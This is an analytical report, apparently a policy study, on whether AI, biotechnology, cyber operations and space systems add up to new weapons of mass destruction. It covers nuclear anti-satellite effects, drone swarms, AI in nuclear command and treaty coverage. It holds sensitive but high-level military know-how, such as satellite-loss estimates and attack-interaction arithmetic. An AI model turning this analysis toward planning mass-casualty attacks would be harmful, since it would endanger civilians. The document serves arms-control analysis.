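|---|---|---|
| 1 megaton | 98% lost in a week | 72% lost in a week, 97% in 15 days |
| 100 kilotons | 90% lost in about a month | 90% lost in about three months |
| 10 kilotons | 92% lost in a year | 19% lost in a year |

These figures are for an unusually damaging location. When Petersen and colleagues moved the explosion to parts of the Indian Ocean or Indonesia near the magnetic equator, the electrons ran into the atmosphere and no lasting belt formed. They also assumed that every satellite had the same shielding and tolerance, but real satellites vary. Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026) gives a lower expert estimate that about a third of satellites in low orbit would fail within hours or days.

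Dead satellites cannot steer out of each other's way. In the model, about 19 collisions occurred in the first year after the explosion, compared with about one without it. Each collision creates fragments that can hit other satellites and make more fragments. In 1978, NASA scientist Donald Kessler and a colleague warned that this could eventually become a chain reaction, even without new launches.

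Such a cascade could start without a nuclear weapon. In 2007, China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile, leaving more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* traces a working weapon to that test. But a cascade is slow. Petersen and colleagues expected 26 collisions in the decade after the explosion, compared with 12 without it, and thought runaway growth possible over centuries. Air resistance would clear many of the lower satellites within a few years. A cascade would be of little use to an attacker who wanted to kill people, because it would take decades and mostly damage machinery.

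The navigation satellites would also probably survive the modelled explosion, because they orbit at about 20,000 kilometres and the main radiation belt would extend only a little over 3,000 kilometres above the equator. Low orbit is mostly used for communications, imaging and some weather satellites.

A nuclear explosion in space could kill many more people through its electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can induce damaging currents in power lines and electronics. Petersen and colleagues thought the pulse could reach much of a continent and would probably cause severe damage on the ground, though they did not model this damage. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb called Starfish Prime about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Kari Bingen, a space security specialist quoted in Cole's *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, described disruption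 to power and radio in Hawaii, hundreds of miles away, though the explosion did not black out the islands.

Estimates of what an electromagnetic pulse would do to a modern country range from a bad blackout to the end of society. In 2008 William Graham, who chaired a US commission on the subject, told Congress that a 90% death toll within a year was in the right range, although the figure came from a novel. The Electric Power Research Institute, which US power companies fund, concluded in 2019 that a pulse could black out several states but would damage few large transformers. The death toll might resemble that of the 2003 blackout if the institute is right, but would exceed that of any war if Graham is right. The death rate in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria is reason enough to take the danger seriously without accepting the 90% figure.

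None of this affects the classification, because a nuclear bomb is a WMD even if it explodes in orbit and kills nobody. On the evidence so far, a debris cloud that disabled the same satellites would not be a WMD, and AI is not essential to either.

### Is Russia about to put one in orbit?

US officials first publicly accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon in 2024. They linked the programme to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched shortly before invading Ukraine. Russia said the satellite was for testing equipment under radiation. SWP, a German research institute, is certain that Russia has a nuclear anti-satellite programme but does not consider Cosmos 2553 an active weapon. The Jerusalem Post reports that the satellite has been tumbling and may no longer work.

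On 23 November 2026 three German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch another satellite, Sputnik-S, with a nuclear warhead on board. It had reportedly been ready near Moscow for several years. According to Meduza, the services had warned in early November that Russia could launch it within 60 days, that is, by early January 2027. The Russian embassy in Germany rejected such accusations as propaganda, and Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the reports were hardly worth taking seriously.

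Outsiders cannot easily judge the warning. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, pointed out that the German reporters wrote both that Russia "could" launch the satellite and that it "apparently plans" to, so he could not tell how likely the analysts thought a launch was or how confident they were. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) treats the German investigation as corroboration of earlier work by the American columnist David Ignatius. It corroborates that work only if their sources were independent, and both may have relied on the same intelligence.

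The US Defense Intelligence Agency also concluded in 2026 that Russia was developing a nuclear-armed satellite. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) reports that it could disable thousands of satellites. But Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Cole that the evidence of anything nuclear was "extremely thin". He also thought that keeping a weapon in orbit was not the best way to carry out such an attack. A missile could presumably launch the same warhead when Russia wanted to use it.

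The programme may well exist even if no launch is imminent. A launch would not reveal what was on board unless some government had better evidence than it has published.

### How AI makes satellites more useful to weapons

Satellites take far more pictures than human analysts can examine. Developers therefore train image-recognition systems on pictures in which people have marked ships, aircraft or vehicles. The trained system marks similar-looking places in new pictures and gives each one a score. An analyst or another satellite can then look more closely. Other programs compare pictures of the same place on different days and flag changes. The United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025) reports that some states have already tested or fielded military AI systems that sort and analyse surveillance data.

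Searching a large area produces many false alarms. Suppose an army divides imagery of a region into one million small images, 100 of which contain a missile launcher, and uses an AI system that finds 99% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of empty images. The system will find 99 launchers and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Even a system this accurate usually needs a second check before anyone fires, but it reduces the number of images to check from one million to about 10,000.

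AI also helps operators track satellites. Radars and telescopes measure an object's position, and software calculates its orbit and predicts its path. Machine learning can improve these predictions or detect that a satellite has moved unexpectedly. Some satellites already avoid collisions without waiting for a human command, although much of the software that does this is conventional rather than modern AI. In October 2025, researchers in Würzburg, Germany, turned a small satellite in orbit using a neural network they had trained in simulation.

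The same abilities would help a satellite approach another one to inspect, repair or damage it. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) quotes an American general who said in 2025 that Chinese satellites were "practicing dogfighting". Automatic steering could matter a great deal in such a contest because a controller on the ground may not have a constant link to the satellite, but the losses would be machines rather than people.

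Satellites may contribute more to killing by finding targets for weapons on the ground. In an opening statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the head of US Space Command listed China's "space-enabled kill chains" among new threats. A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. The Arms Control Association cites a CNN report that Russia gave Iran satellite intelligence before a missile attack on an American base in Saudi Arabia on 27 March 2026. The attack wounded 12 people and destroyed a radar aircraft. Iran's missiles carried conventional explosives, and better targeting information did not make them WMD.

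Satellites could also help an army direct a swarm of thousands of armed drones far beyond the range of local radio, but this would not settle whether the swarm counts as a single weapon.

### Could there be a non-nuclear space WMD?

The evidence so far suggests that space technology adds a mass-casualty weapon only when that weapon is nuclear. Otherwise, it mainly makes people more vulnerable, because they depend on satellites, and helps armies find and hit distant targets. There are two reasonable ways to challenge this conclusion.

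Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that technology for pushing an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. An asteroid of that size hitting a city at a typical speed would release more energy than 100 megatons of TNT. A deliberately redirected asteroid would therefore meet the 1948 test on scale. It would also meet the test on kind, because it would kill by impact, which is outside the four recognised categories.

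An asteroid would also be a very poor weapon. The attacker would have to find a suitable one, steer it very precisely for years, and hope that nobody noticed or pushed it back. A state able to do this would have much quicker ways to destroy a city. AI could help with the calculations, but the calculations are not what makes the plan impractical.

The other challenge, a long loss of satellite services, is harder to dismiss. Fortune (2025) reports that Mike Turner, a US congressman, warned that a nuclear anti-satellite weapon could make low orbit unusable for up to a year, causing economic upheaval and greater exposure to nuclear attack. Other weapons could in principle do much of that damage. SpaceX runs more than half of all active satellites, so a malicious software update might disable thousands at once. Satellites in higher orbits are also at risk. The U.S. Space Force cites an intelligence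 assessment that China probably intends to field weapons able to reach 36,000 kilometres, where many weather and communications satellites orbit.

If satellite timing, communications and storm warnings all failed for months, people would die in hospitals, in accidents and in cyclones that arrived with too little warning. Nobody has a good estimate of how many. That is enough to conclude that satellites matter more to survival than most people realise, but not yet that disabling them is mass destruction. The second conclusion would need a plausible account of how as many people could die as in a long national blackout, despite backup clocks, ground cables and weather stations that do not depend on satellites.

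### What governments have said at the UN

In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing WMD in orbit. Their draft would also have urged states not to develop WMD specifically designed for that purpose. Russia vetoed it and China abstained. Russia argued for a wider ban on all weapons in space, but its own draft failed the following month with seven of the 15 votes.

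The General Assembly was less divided. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution called "Weapons of mass destruction in outer space" by 167 votes to four, with six abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024*. The resolution, which is not itself legally binding, affirmed that states must comply with the Outer Space Treaty.

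The same session was far more divided over a resolution on "further practical measures" to prevent an arms race in space, the approach Russia and China favoured. It passed by 128 votes to 50, with eight abstentions. Nearly every government accepts that WMD should stay out of orbit, but there is no similar agreement on other space weapons.

A UN working group on preventing an arms race in space is due to continue until 2028. Its task became harder on 14 September 2026, when the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, acknowledged for the first time that the United States had weapons in orbit. He gave no details. The Arms Control Association notes that the Outer Space Treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit but does not forbid non-nuclear weapons in the same way.

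## Is the combination more dangerous than its parts?

Neither biology, cyber nor space has on its own produced a practical weapon that is both new in kind and deadly enough to count as a WMD. The case for a new kind of weapon therefore depends on the premise that the fields reinforce one another, so that judging them separately understates the danger.

### Defining the claim

Suppose one attack would kill *a* people by itself and another would kill *b*. The fields reinforce each other if the two attacks together would kill more than *a* + *b*. The interaction between the attacks is the number of extra deaths.

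In an invented example, an epidemic alone would kill 10,000 people in a city, and a computer outage in its hospitals alone would kill 500. If both happen at once, sick people cannot get treatment in time, and deaths from the epidemic rise by half, to 15,000. The outage's own 500 victims bring the total to 15,500, or slightly less if some of them would also have died of the disease. The combination therefore kills at least 15,000 people, compared with 10,500 if the two separate death tolls are added.

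This is a large interaction, but it doesn't create a new class of weapon. At least 15,000 of the victims, or about 97%, die of an infection. If somebody released the pathogen deliberately, those victims die from a biological weapon, which the outage made deadlier by removing part of the defence against it.

Preventing the pathogen's release would save 15,000 lives, and preventing the outage would save 5,500. The total, 20,500, exceeds the number of deaths because it counts 5,000 people twice. They died of the disease but would have survived without the outage. An advocate might reply that the outage therefore bears more responsibility for the deaths, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide those 5,000 between the two attacks. But the 1948 definition classifies weapons and does not divide responsibility for deaths.

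A combination can be far more dangerous than its parts and still belong to an existing class of weapon. In the 1980s the United States made artillery shells that held two chemicals in separate containers. The chemicals mixed in flight to form sarin. Neither was nearly as poisonous as sarin, but governments still regarded the shells as chemical weapons.

Two attacks together can also do less harm than the sum of what each would do alone. Many of the same frail people may die in either attack, so adding the two death tolls would count them twice. A blackout that closed schools, offices and railways might even slow an epidemic by keeping people apart.

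The interaction also matters only if both attacks work. The table uses the same invented figures and assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. The middle column shows the average number of deaths without the interaction, and the last column shows how many the interaction adds.

| Chance that each attack works | Average deaths without interaction | Added by interaction |
|---|---|---|
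| 10% | 1,050 | 50 (5%) |
| 50% | 5,250 | 1,250 (24%) |
| 90% | 9,450 | 4,050 (43%) |
| 100% | 10,500 | 5,000 (48%) |

Unreliable attackers therefore gain little from combining attacks. If AI made each attack much more likely to succeed, the interaction between attacks would matter more, so the case that the fields reinforce one another is stronger if AI raises capability. The table favors the attacker because it assumes that two successful attacks would also happen at the right time.

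### Three kinds of interaction

Writers on convergence rarely make this calculation. *BIO PLUS X* (Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, 2019), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that the term has no agreed definition. It treats convergence as a spectrum, on which technologies move closer together but need not merge. Chemistry and biology have largely converged, whereas 3D printing and biology overlap only in particular uses, such as printing living tissue. The word covers at least three kinds of interaction, with different consequences for weapons.

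One technology can help people build another. In a robotic laboratory, machines run experiments day and night, and an AI system analyses the data to guide the next experiments. Brockmann and colleagues describe a 2018 contract for similar work from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Some companies let customers run experiments on their robots over the internet. But customers needed a link to a company or university, and turning genetic data into a working virus still took considerable expertise. 3D printing added little, because most laboratory equipment was easier to buy.

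In *WMD in the Digital Age* (2018), Natasha Bajema, then at the US National Defense University, expected such barriers to fall as skill moved from people into design files, automated machines and videos. She called this "embedded expertise". The Cambridge trial of 2025 only partly supports her prediction. Novices found videos their most helpful resource, but very few finished the core tasks. In any case, this kind of interaction offers a new way to obtain an existing type of weapon.

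One technology can also remove the defences against another, as the outage does in the invented example. Potter, Ayala and Palmer (2020), in *Biocybersecurity*, argued that an attack on both a population's health and its infrastructure would be much more effective than an attack on either alone. They offered imagined scenarios but no data or model to show how large the effect would be.

A real case came close in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a cyberattack forced the university hospital in Brno, in the Czech Republic, to shut down its computer network. The hospital, which had one of the country's larger Covid testing laboratories, postponed operations and sent some patients elsewhere. Nobody seems to have shown that the attack increased deaths from Covid, so the case supports the mechanism but does little to show how large the effect is.

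The defences at risk include the measures that stop weapons from spreading. In 2003 American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, supplied by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network. Bajema suggested that a similar network could in future send design files to small workshops with 3D printers, leaving fewer shipments to intercept. That would make a nuclear programme harder to detect without changing the bomb itself.

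Finally, Rickli and Vllasi (2025) warned in *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk* that interdependence between countries and infrastructure lets harm in one place cause failures elsewhere. Jean-Marc Rickli is the researcher who spoke about scalability in Geneva in 2020.

A single attack can cause this kind of interaction, which makes it easy to count the same harm twice. The estimate of 90 extra deaths in the New York blackout already includes any caused by the failure of water pumps and lifts. Adding a separate toll for "cascading effects" would count those deaths again.

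Rickli and Vllasi also objected to defining catastrophe by a number of deaths. One proposed threshold is 100 million, and they asked whether a disaster that killed 99 million would fall short. They preferred to ask which functions a society cannot do without, and whether an attack would stop them. This is a sensible way to decide what to protect, but it is less useful for classifying weapons, because the 1948 definition requires a comparison of destructive effect, and a society can lose an important function for a week without many people dying.

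### AI in nuclear command

The clearest example of technologies reinforcing one another involves nuclear weapons, which have existed since 1945. Nuclear command and control is the system through which a government detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its forces. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and ground-based radars detect the missiles later in flight. Communication networks carry the data to officers, who assess it and advise the leader. AI could help interpret sensor data, prepare target plans or compare possible responses.

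Separate sensors protect against mistakes. On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed it. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

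As a hypothetical example, suppose that satellites and radar each have a one-in-1,000 chance of giving a false alarm in a given period. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong at once is one in a million. But if the same AI software interprets both sets of data, or an intruder can alter both, a single fault or intrusion could produce two false alarms that seem to confirm each other. The chance of a double false alarm could then rise towards one in 1,000. This loss of independence is a real problem in any system with backups.

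AI could also make false alarms less likely. A well-trained program might recognise sunlight on clouds, and faster analysis could give a leader more time to think. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on how often the software fails in unfamiliar situations. Nobody can measure that failure rate directly, because there has never been a large nuclear attack for the software to learn from.

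The United States already uses AI in its nuclear forces, though apparently not to make launch decisions. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for those forces, said that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and that it helped to analyse large streams of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted him in a speech in Italy that July, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

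Kimball worried that speed could weaken human oversight of the plans behind a decision as well as the decision itself. A president might personally choose among three options without knowing that a program had discarded a fourth. A promise that a human will always give the order would not prevent this.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding that humans keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The vote was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine states that voted against it have nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

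These governments may have objected to the General Assembly setting rules for their nuclear forces, so their votes are not evidence that they want machines to launch missiles. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom also neither opposed nor abstained on a wider resolution about military AI, which passed by 167 votes to five at the same session.

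The text covers communications as well as launch decisions, so a government could also worry that it restricts software that merely routes messages or detects intruders. It does not specify how much oversight is enough, and an officer who has 30 seconds to approve a program's advice may have little real control. Outsiders could not check compliance without access to highly secret software. Supporters can fairly answer that a resolution with no legal force can state a principle and leave the details to later talks.

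Those talks have made little progress with the countries that matter most. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for states that join it, ended their first review conference with a similar call for human control. None of them has nuclear weapons that AI could command, and WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

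AI in nuclear command is among the strongest examples of reinforcement. A hacked satellite feed, faulty software or a missile in its silo kills nobody by itself, but together they could start a war that killed tens of millions of people. Almost all the harm would come from the interaction. The weapon would still be nuclear. One could call the arrangement a new system in the sense the Soviet Union used in 1977, since new technical support would make a known weapon more dangerous. But the danger is that somebody would use it by mistake, and the explosion would be no larger than before.

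### Are drone swarms WMD?

Armed drone swarms are the AI weapon that people most often describe as a WMD. Unlike a hacked warning system, a swarm could kill without using any of the four recognised kinds of WMD, so it is the best candidate for meeting the tests of both scale and kind.

Zachary Kallenborn, an American specialist in drones and WMD, made the case in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He limited it to "armed, fully autonomous drone swarms", meaning groups of drones that work together and move and choose targets without human control. This excludes a hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots, as well as unarmed drones such as those used in light shows.

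He argues first that a swarm can grow until it passes any casualty threshold. Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, and he said the larger group could certainly cause mass casualties if each drone carried a bomb. He also argues that such a swarm cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. As a swarm grows, people can no longer supervise every drone, so software has to decide whether somebody is holding a rifle or a rake, or whether a soldier is too badly wounded to fight.

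#### Scale

Intel's drones followed planned routes and carried lights, so they showed that many drones can fly together, but not that they can find and kill people. If half of 2,018 armed drones got past the defences and half of those killed one person each, about 500 people would die. At that rate, matching the death toll at Hiroshima would take 560,000 drones.

That number is conceivable for a state at war, since Ukraine says it made more than two million drones in 2024. But armies there use drones over months, and individual pilots control most of them. Small drones also have short ranges, and Brockmann and colleagues noted that a popular model could fly for only half an hour. Launching half a million at one city would be a huge undertaking, although a swarm would need far fewer to match the weaker weapons on the 1948 list.

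Scalability does not distinguish drones from other weapons, because enough rifles or ordinary bombs can also pass any threshold for mass destruction. Kallenborn needs to show that a swarm is one weapon rather than many. His best evidence is that the drones share information and work towards a common goal. This distinguishes them from the Tokyo firebombs, which could not communicate, although American crews dropped the bombs so that separate fires would merge.

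The test for interaction can show how much cooperation adds. Suppose a defender can stop 100 drones at once and an attacker has 1,000. No drones get through if they arrive in ten separate waves of 100, but 900 do if they all arrive together. This interaction is very large, but it comes from numbers and timing and requires little AI.

Drones that share information can also spread themselves across more targets. If 1,000 drones each picked one of 1,000 targets at random, they would reach only about 630, because many would pick the same ones. Drones that coordinated could reach nearly all of them. In this example, AI makes the swarm about 60% more effective, a substantial improvement in a conventional weapon but not obviously a new category of weapon.

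Kallenborn acknowledged much of the uncertainty, writing that the harm would depend heavily on the defences and that cities might hang nets everywhere. The nearest real example he found was an attack by ten crude drones on a Russian base in Syria in January 2018, and the two sides disagreed about the damage. In his longer study for a US Air Force research centre, he concluded that swarms could be effective mass-casualty weapons but would probably be poor strategic deterrents. *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a publicity note for a talk by Kallenborn, compares swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and perhaps small nuclear ones. That range is so wide that a swarm could match the least destructive of these weapons and still fall far short of the most destructive.

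#### Discrimination

The argument about civilians is weaker, because the 1948 definition does not mention whether a weapon can distinguish civilians from soldiers. Landmines cannot, but they are not WMD. Kallenborn also called swarms "inherently" unable to make this distinction, while accepting that it is easier at sea, where warships look different from most civilian vessels and no trees block the view. The ability therefore depends on software and surroundings, and image recognition has improved a good deal since he wrote.

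A drone swarm's ability to discriminate between targets is a poor guide to whether it could kill on a mass scale, so better software would not necessarily make swarms less frightening. Choussat (2026) argued that drones intended for mass killing face few remaining technical barriers, because an attacker who wants to kill civilians needs drones that can find and follow any human being, not ones that can identify soldiers. At the other extreme, a swarm that could reliably pick out members of one ethnic group would be terrible precisely because it discriminated so well.

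#### A new category or a new function?

In *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, a course for the European Union, Schoernig and Sauer by contrast regard autonomy in weapons as a change in how people and machines divide the work, not as "a new weapons category". Hitting a target involves finding it, fixing its position, tracking it and deciding to attack, and a machine may do some of these jobs while a person does the others. Many weapons already navigate or track targets by themselves.

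This does not directly refute Kallenborn, who was writing about a particular kind of swarm, not autonomy in general, but it does show a difficulty with his category. He accepted that full autonomy exists mainly in code and would be hard to verify. One software update could therefore turn drones into WMD, and another could turn them back, without any change that an inspector could see from outside.

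Governments have so far treated autonomous weapons as a problem for conventional arms control. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 164 to six, with seven abstentions, to encourage further work under a treaty on certain conventional weapons. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that talks in November 2026 ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, and that Russian opposition weakened the outcome.

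A very large swarm could still meet the 1948 test if governments agreed to count it as one weapon and if it could kill thousands of people despite a city's defences. Neither condition is impossible, but for now a swarm is best described as a new system for delivering ordinary explosives. If the drones carried a nerve agent or a pathogen, they would be delivering a chemical or biological weapon, which already counts as a weapon of mass destruction whether or not the swarm does.

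### Evidence for an attack that combines all four

No publicly known attack has combined AI, biology, cyber operations and space systems, and no published experiment seems to have tested such a combination. The closest thing is an invented news report at the start of Bajema's paper, in which terrorists use a swarm of drones to release a laboratory-made virus over a sports stadium. She wrote that the potential for such an attack "already exists today", but also that there were few direct links so far between emerging technologies and WMD. Five months later, Brockmann and colleagues knew of no case of anyone using drones to spread a weaponised biological agent.

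There is more evidence about smaller combinations. Four fields can form six pairs, and the evidence is very uneven.

| Pair | Best public evidence that one strengthens the other | How people would mostly die |
|---|---|---|
| AI and cyber | Intrusions that used AI tools | Loss of services |
| AI and biology | Working viruses designed with AI, harmless to people | Infection |
| AI and space | Faster searches of satellite images for targets | Conventional weapons |
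| Cyber and space | The 2022 attack on Viasat's network | Loss of services |
| Cyber and biology | Hospital cyberattacks during the Covid-19 pandemic | Infection |
| Biology and space | None obvious | Unclear |

AI appears in half the pairs because it is a general tool, which helps explain why the combination can seem more unified than it is. Nuclear command involves AI, cyber and space technologies, but not biotechnology.

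The lack of known cases is weak evidence about the future, since a state would keep such a programme secret and AI is improving quickly. Still, each added technology is another thing that can go wrong for the attacker, so it has to add enough harm to justify including it. Space technology is the least likely to meet that condition when combined with biology, because infected people spread a contagious disease without any help from satellites.

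## Do existing treaties already cover these weapons?

The two treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons define them by the purpose for which an agent is held, so it makes no legal difference whether a person, a computer program or evolution designed the agent. No comparable treaty bans cyber weapons or non-nuclear weapons in space. International law restricts how governments may use these weapons, mostly in wartime, but leaves governments largely free to build and keep them.

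### Bans based on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and has been in force since 1975. Its central promise is in Article I, which appears on the *Biological Weapons Convention* page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Parties may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Peaceful purposes include preventing disease and protecting people against it. Article I also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

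Lawyers call this a *general purpose criterion*. If the treaty had listed banned germs instead, a weapon-maker could have evaded it by making one not on the list. A laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax for vaccine research, but a government would struggle to justify keeping ten tonnes for that purpose. Scientists made the first genetically engineered bacteria in 1973, after the treaty was written, but it covered them without any change to the text.

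The parties have confirmed this reading at the conferences they hold about every five years to review the treaty. Their 2006 declaration, reprinted in the BWC Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011), applies Article I to agents that people have "artificially created or altered", to the components of those agents, to agents that affect animals or plants, and to all relevant developments in the life sciences and other fields. Under the general law of treaties, a later agreement between the parties about a treaty's meaning counts in interpreting it. A government could therefore hardly argue that Article I doesn't cover a plague because it was designed with AI.

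The most recent review, however, ended without consensus on a final declaration, according to the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022). Richard Guthrie, a longtime observer of these meetings, wrote in CBW Events (2022) that the room fell silent when the president asked whether delegates accepted the article-by-article review. But the delegates did not withdraw earlier interpretations by failing to repeat them, and no government seems to have argued that engineered organisms fall outside the treaty.

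The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, follows the same principle. According to the definition published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body, a toxic chemical is one whose "chemical action on life processes" can kill people or animals, disable them temporarily or injure them permanently. It counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The treaty therefore allows a waterworks to keep chlorine for treating water but bans putting that chlorine in a bomb.

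According to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, any chemical intended as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on one of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules. The schedules identify chemicals for declaration and inspection, though people often mistake them for a list of everything the treaty bans.

### The argument against a new treaty

Diplomats who oppose new treaties rely heavily on these definitions. The European Union's *Statement on New types of weapons of mass destruction, Transparency in Armaments* (2026), which its delegation delivered to the Conference on Disarmament on 11 August, called for governments to strengthen existing instruments instead of duplicating them. The delegation said of chemical weapons that "there is no gap requiring new legal instruments."

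That sentence applies only to chemical weapons. On biological weapons, the European Union asked for better implementation, more transparency and full compliance. On military AI, it wanted governments to obey existing international law and keep human control over the use of force. It did not claim that the rules on cyberattacks or satellites were complete.

A separate ban on AI-designed pathogens would imply that the BWC had not already banned them, which is a better argument against duplication than the expense of extra meetings. A government accused of making such a pathogen could then reply that it had never joined the new treaty, which would start with no parties, whereas the BWC has 189.

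A special treaty would also have to define "AI-designed". Suppose a program suggests 100 mutations, and a biologist chooses three of them and adds a fourth. Negotiators could argue for years about whether AI had designed the result. The BWC avoids this question because it bans any organism that has no peaceful justification, however it was designed.

This is a strong argument against new bans on biological and chemical weapons. It is a much weaker argument against new bans on cyber and space weapons, because there is no general ban for a new treaty to undermine.

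### Rules that go beyond germs and poisons

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the only one of these treaties whose application could depend directly on what counts as a "weapon of mass destruction" (WMD). Article IV forbids parties to put nuclear weapons or any other WMD into orbit or station them elsewhere in space, but the treaty does not define WMD. Article IV would ban a non-nuclear device from orbit only if governments agreed that it was a WMD. The article also does not cover a missile launched from the ground at a satellite, because the missile is not stationed in space.

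Treaties bind governments, so on their own they do little about terrorists. The UN Security Council tried to fill that gap in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. Governments must not help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass laws against such groups and control the materials and technology involved. The resolution covers only those three kinds of weapon, so it would not apply to a group planning to flood a town by hacking a dam, although the group would be breaking ordinary criminal law almost anywhere.

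Governments negotiated the Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 to ban the sort of warfare the United States had waged over Vietnam and Laos, where its aircraft seeded clouds to lengthen the rainy season and flood enemy supply routes. The convention forbids hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes to change the Earth or outer space, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Its negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. The convention counts living things as part of the Earth, so it could apply to an organism released to wreck another country's ecosystems. It arguably also applies to a redirected asteroid. But only about 80 countries have joined, the ban protects only those countries, and it does not cover research or possession.

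International humanitarian law, which governs fighting in wartime, applies to all weapons. It requires attackers to distinguish between civilians and soldiers, and it forbids weapons that attackers cannot aim at a military target or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. These rules bind all states, including those that have not joined the main modern treaty containing them, Additional Protocol I of 1977. A malicious program that destroyed safety equipment wherever it spread would almost certainly break these rules.

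Article 56 of the protocol gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations when an attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. This is useful because a single cyberattack could probably kill more people by targeting a dam than by targeting anything else. But the article does not mention chemical plants, so a factory like the one at Bhopal has only the ordinary legal protection of a civilian site.

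The laws of war don't forbid every attack on a power grid. A power station that supplies an army can be a lawful target, but the attacker must call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. Prosecutors could apply the same rules to a cyberattack that caused similar harm, if they could prove who was responsible.

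Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions comes closest to requiring an automatic check on new technology. When a party studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare, it must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. A party that wanted to use an AI agent to attack power stations would have to review the agent first. But governments review their own weapons and need not publish the results, and few are known to have a regular review system. The United States has not joined the protocol, though it conducts its own reviews. A software update can also change how a weapon behaves after lawyers have approved it.

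Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. In peacetime, the UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, and most governments that have taken a position accept that a cyberattack can count as force if its effects resemble those of a bombing. In 2015 a UN expert group also agreed on 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under one of them, a state should not use computer networks to intentionally damage critical infrastructure in ways "contrary to its obligations under international law". This norm mostly restates existing law, but other governments can still cite the norms as an agreed text when they protest.

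### Six cases

The table shows how these rules apply to six possible weapons. The third column applies to states that have joined the BWC and CWC, as nearly all have.

| Case | Main rules | May a state make and keep it as a weapon? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-designed pathogen | BWC, Resolution 1540 | No | Finding out that it exists |
| AI-designed toxin | BWC, CWC, Resolution 1540 | No | Routine inspections focus on listed chemicals |
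| Mirror bacteria | BWC, Resolution 1540 | No | Peaceful research is legal |
| Agent that weakens immunity | BWC or CWC, depending on the agent | No | Linking the agent to later deaths |
| Lethal cyberattack on a power grid | UN Charter, humanitarian law, voluntary norms | Yes | Some attacks on grids are lawful in war |
| Non-nuclear attack on satellites | UN Charter, humanitarian law | Yes, unless it is a WMD in orbit | Armies and civilians share many satellites |

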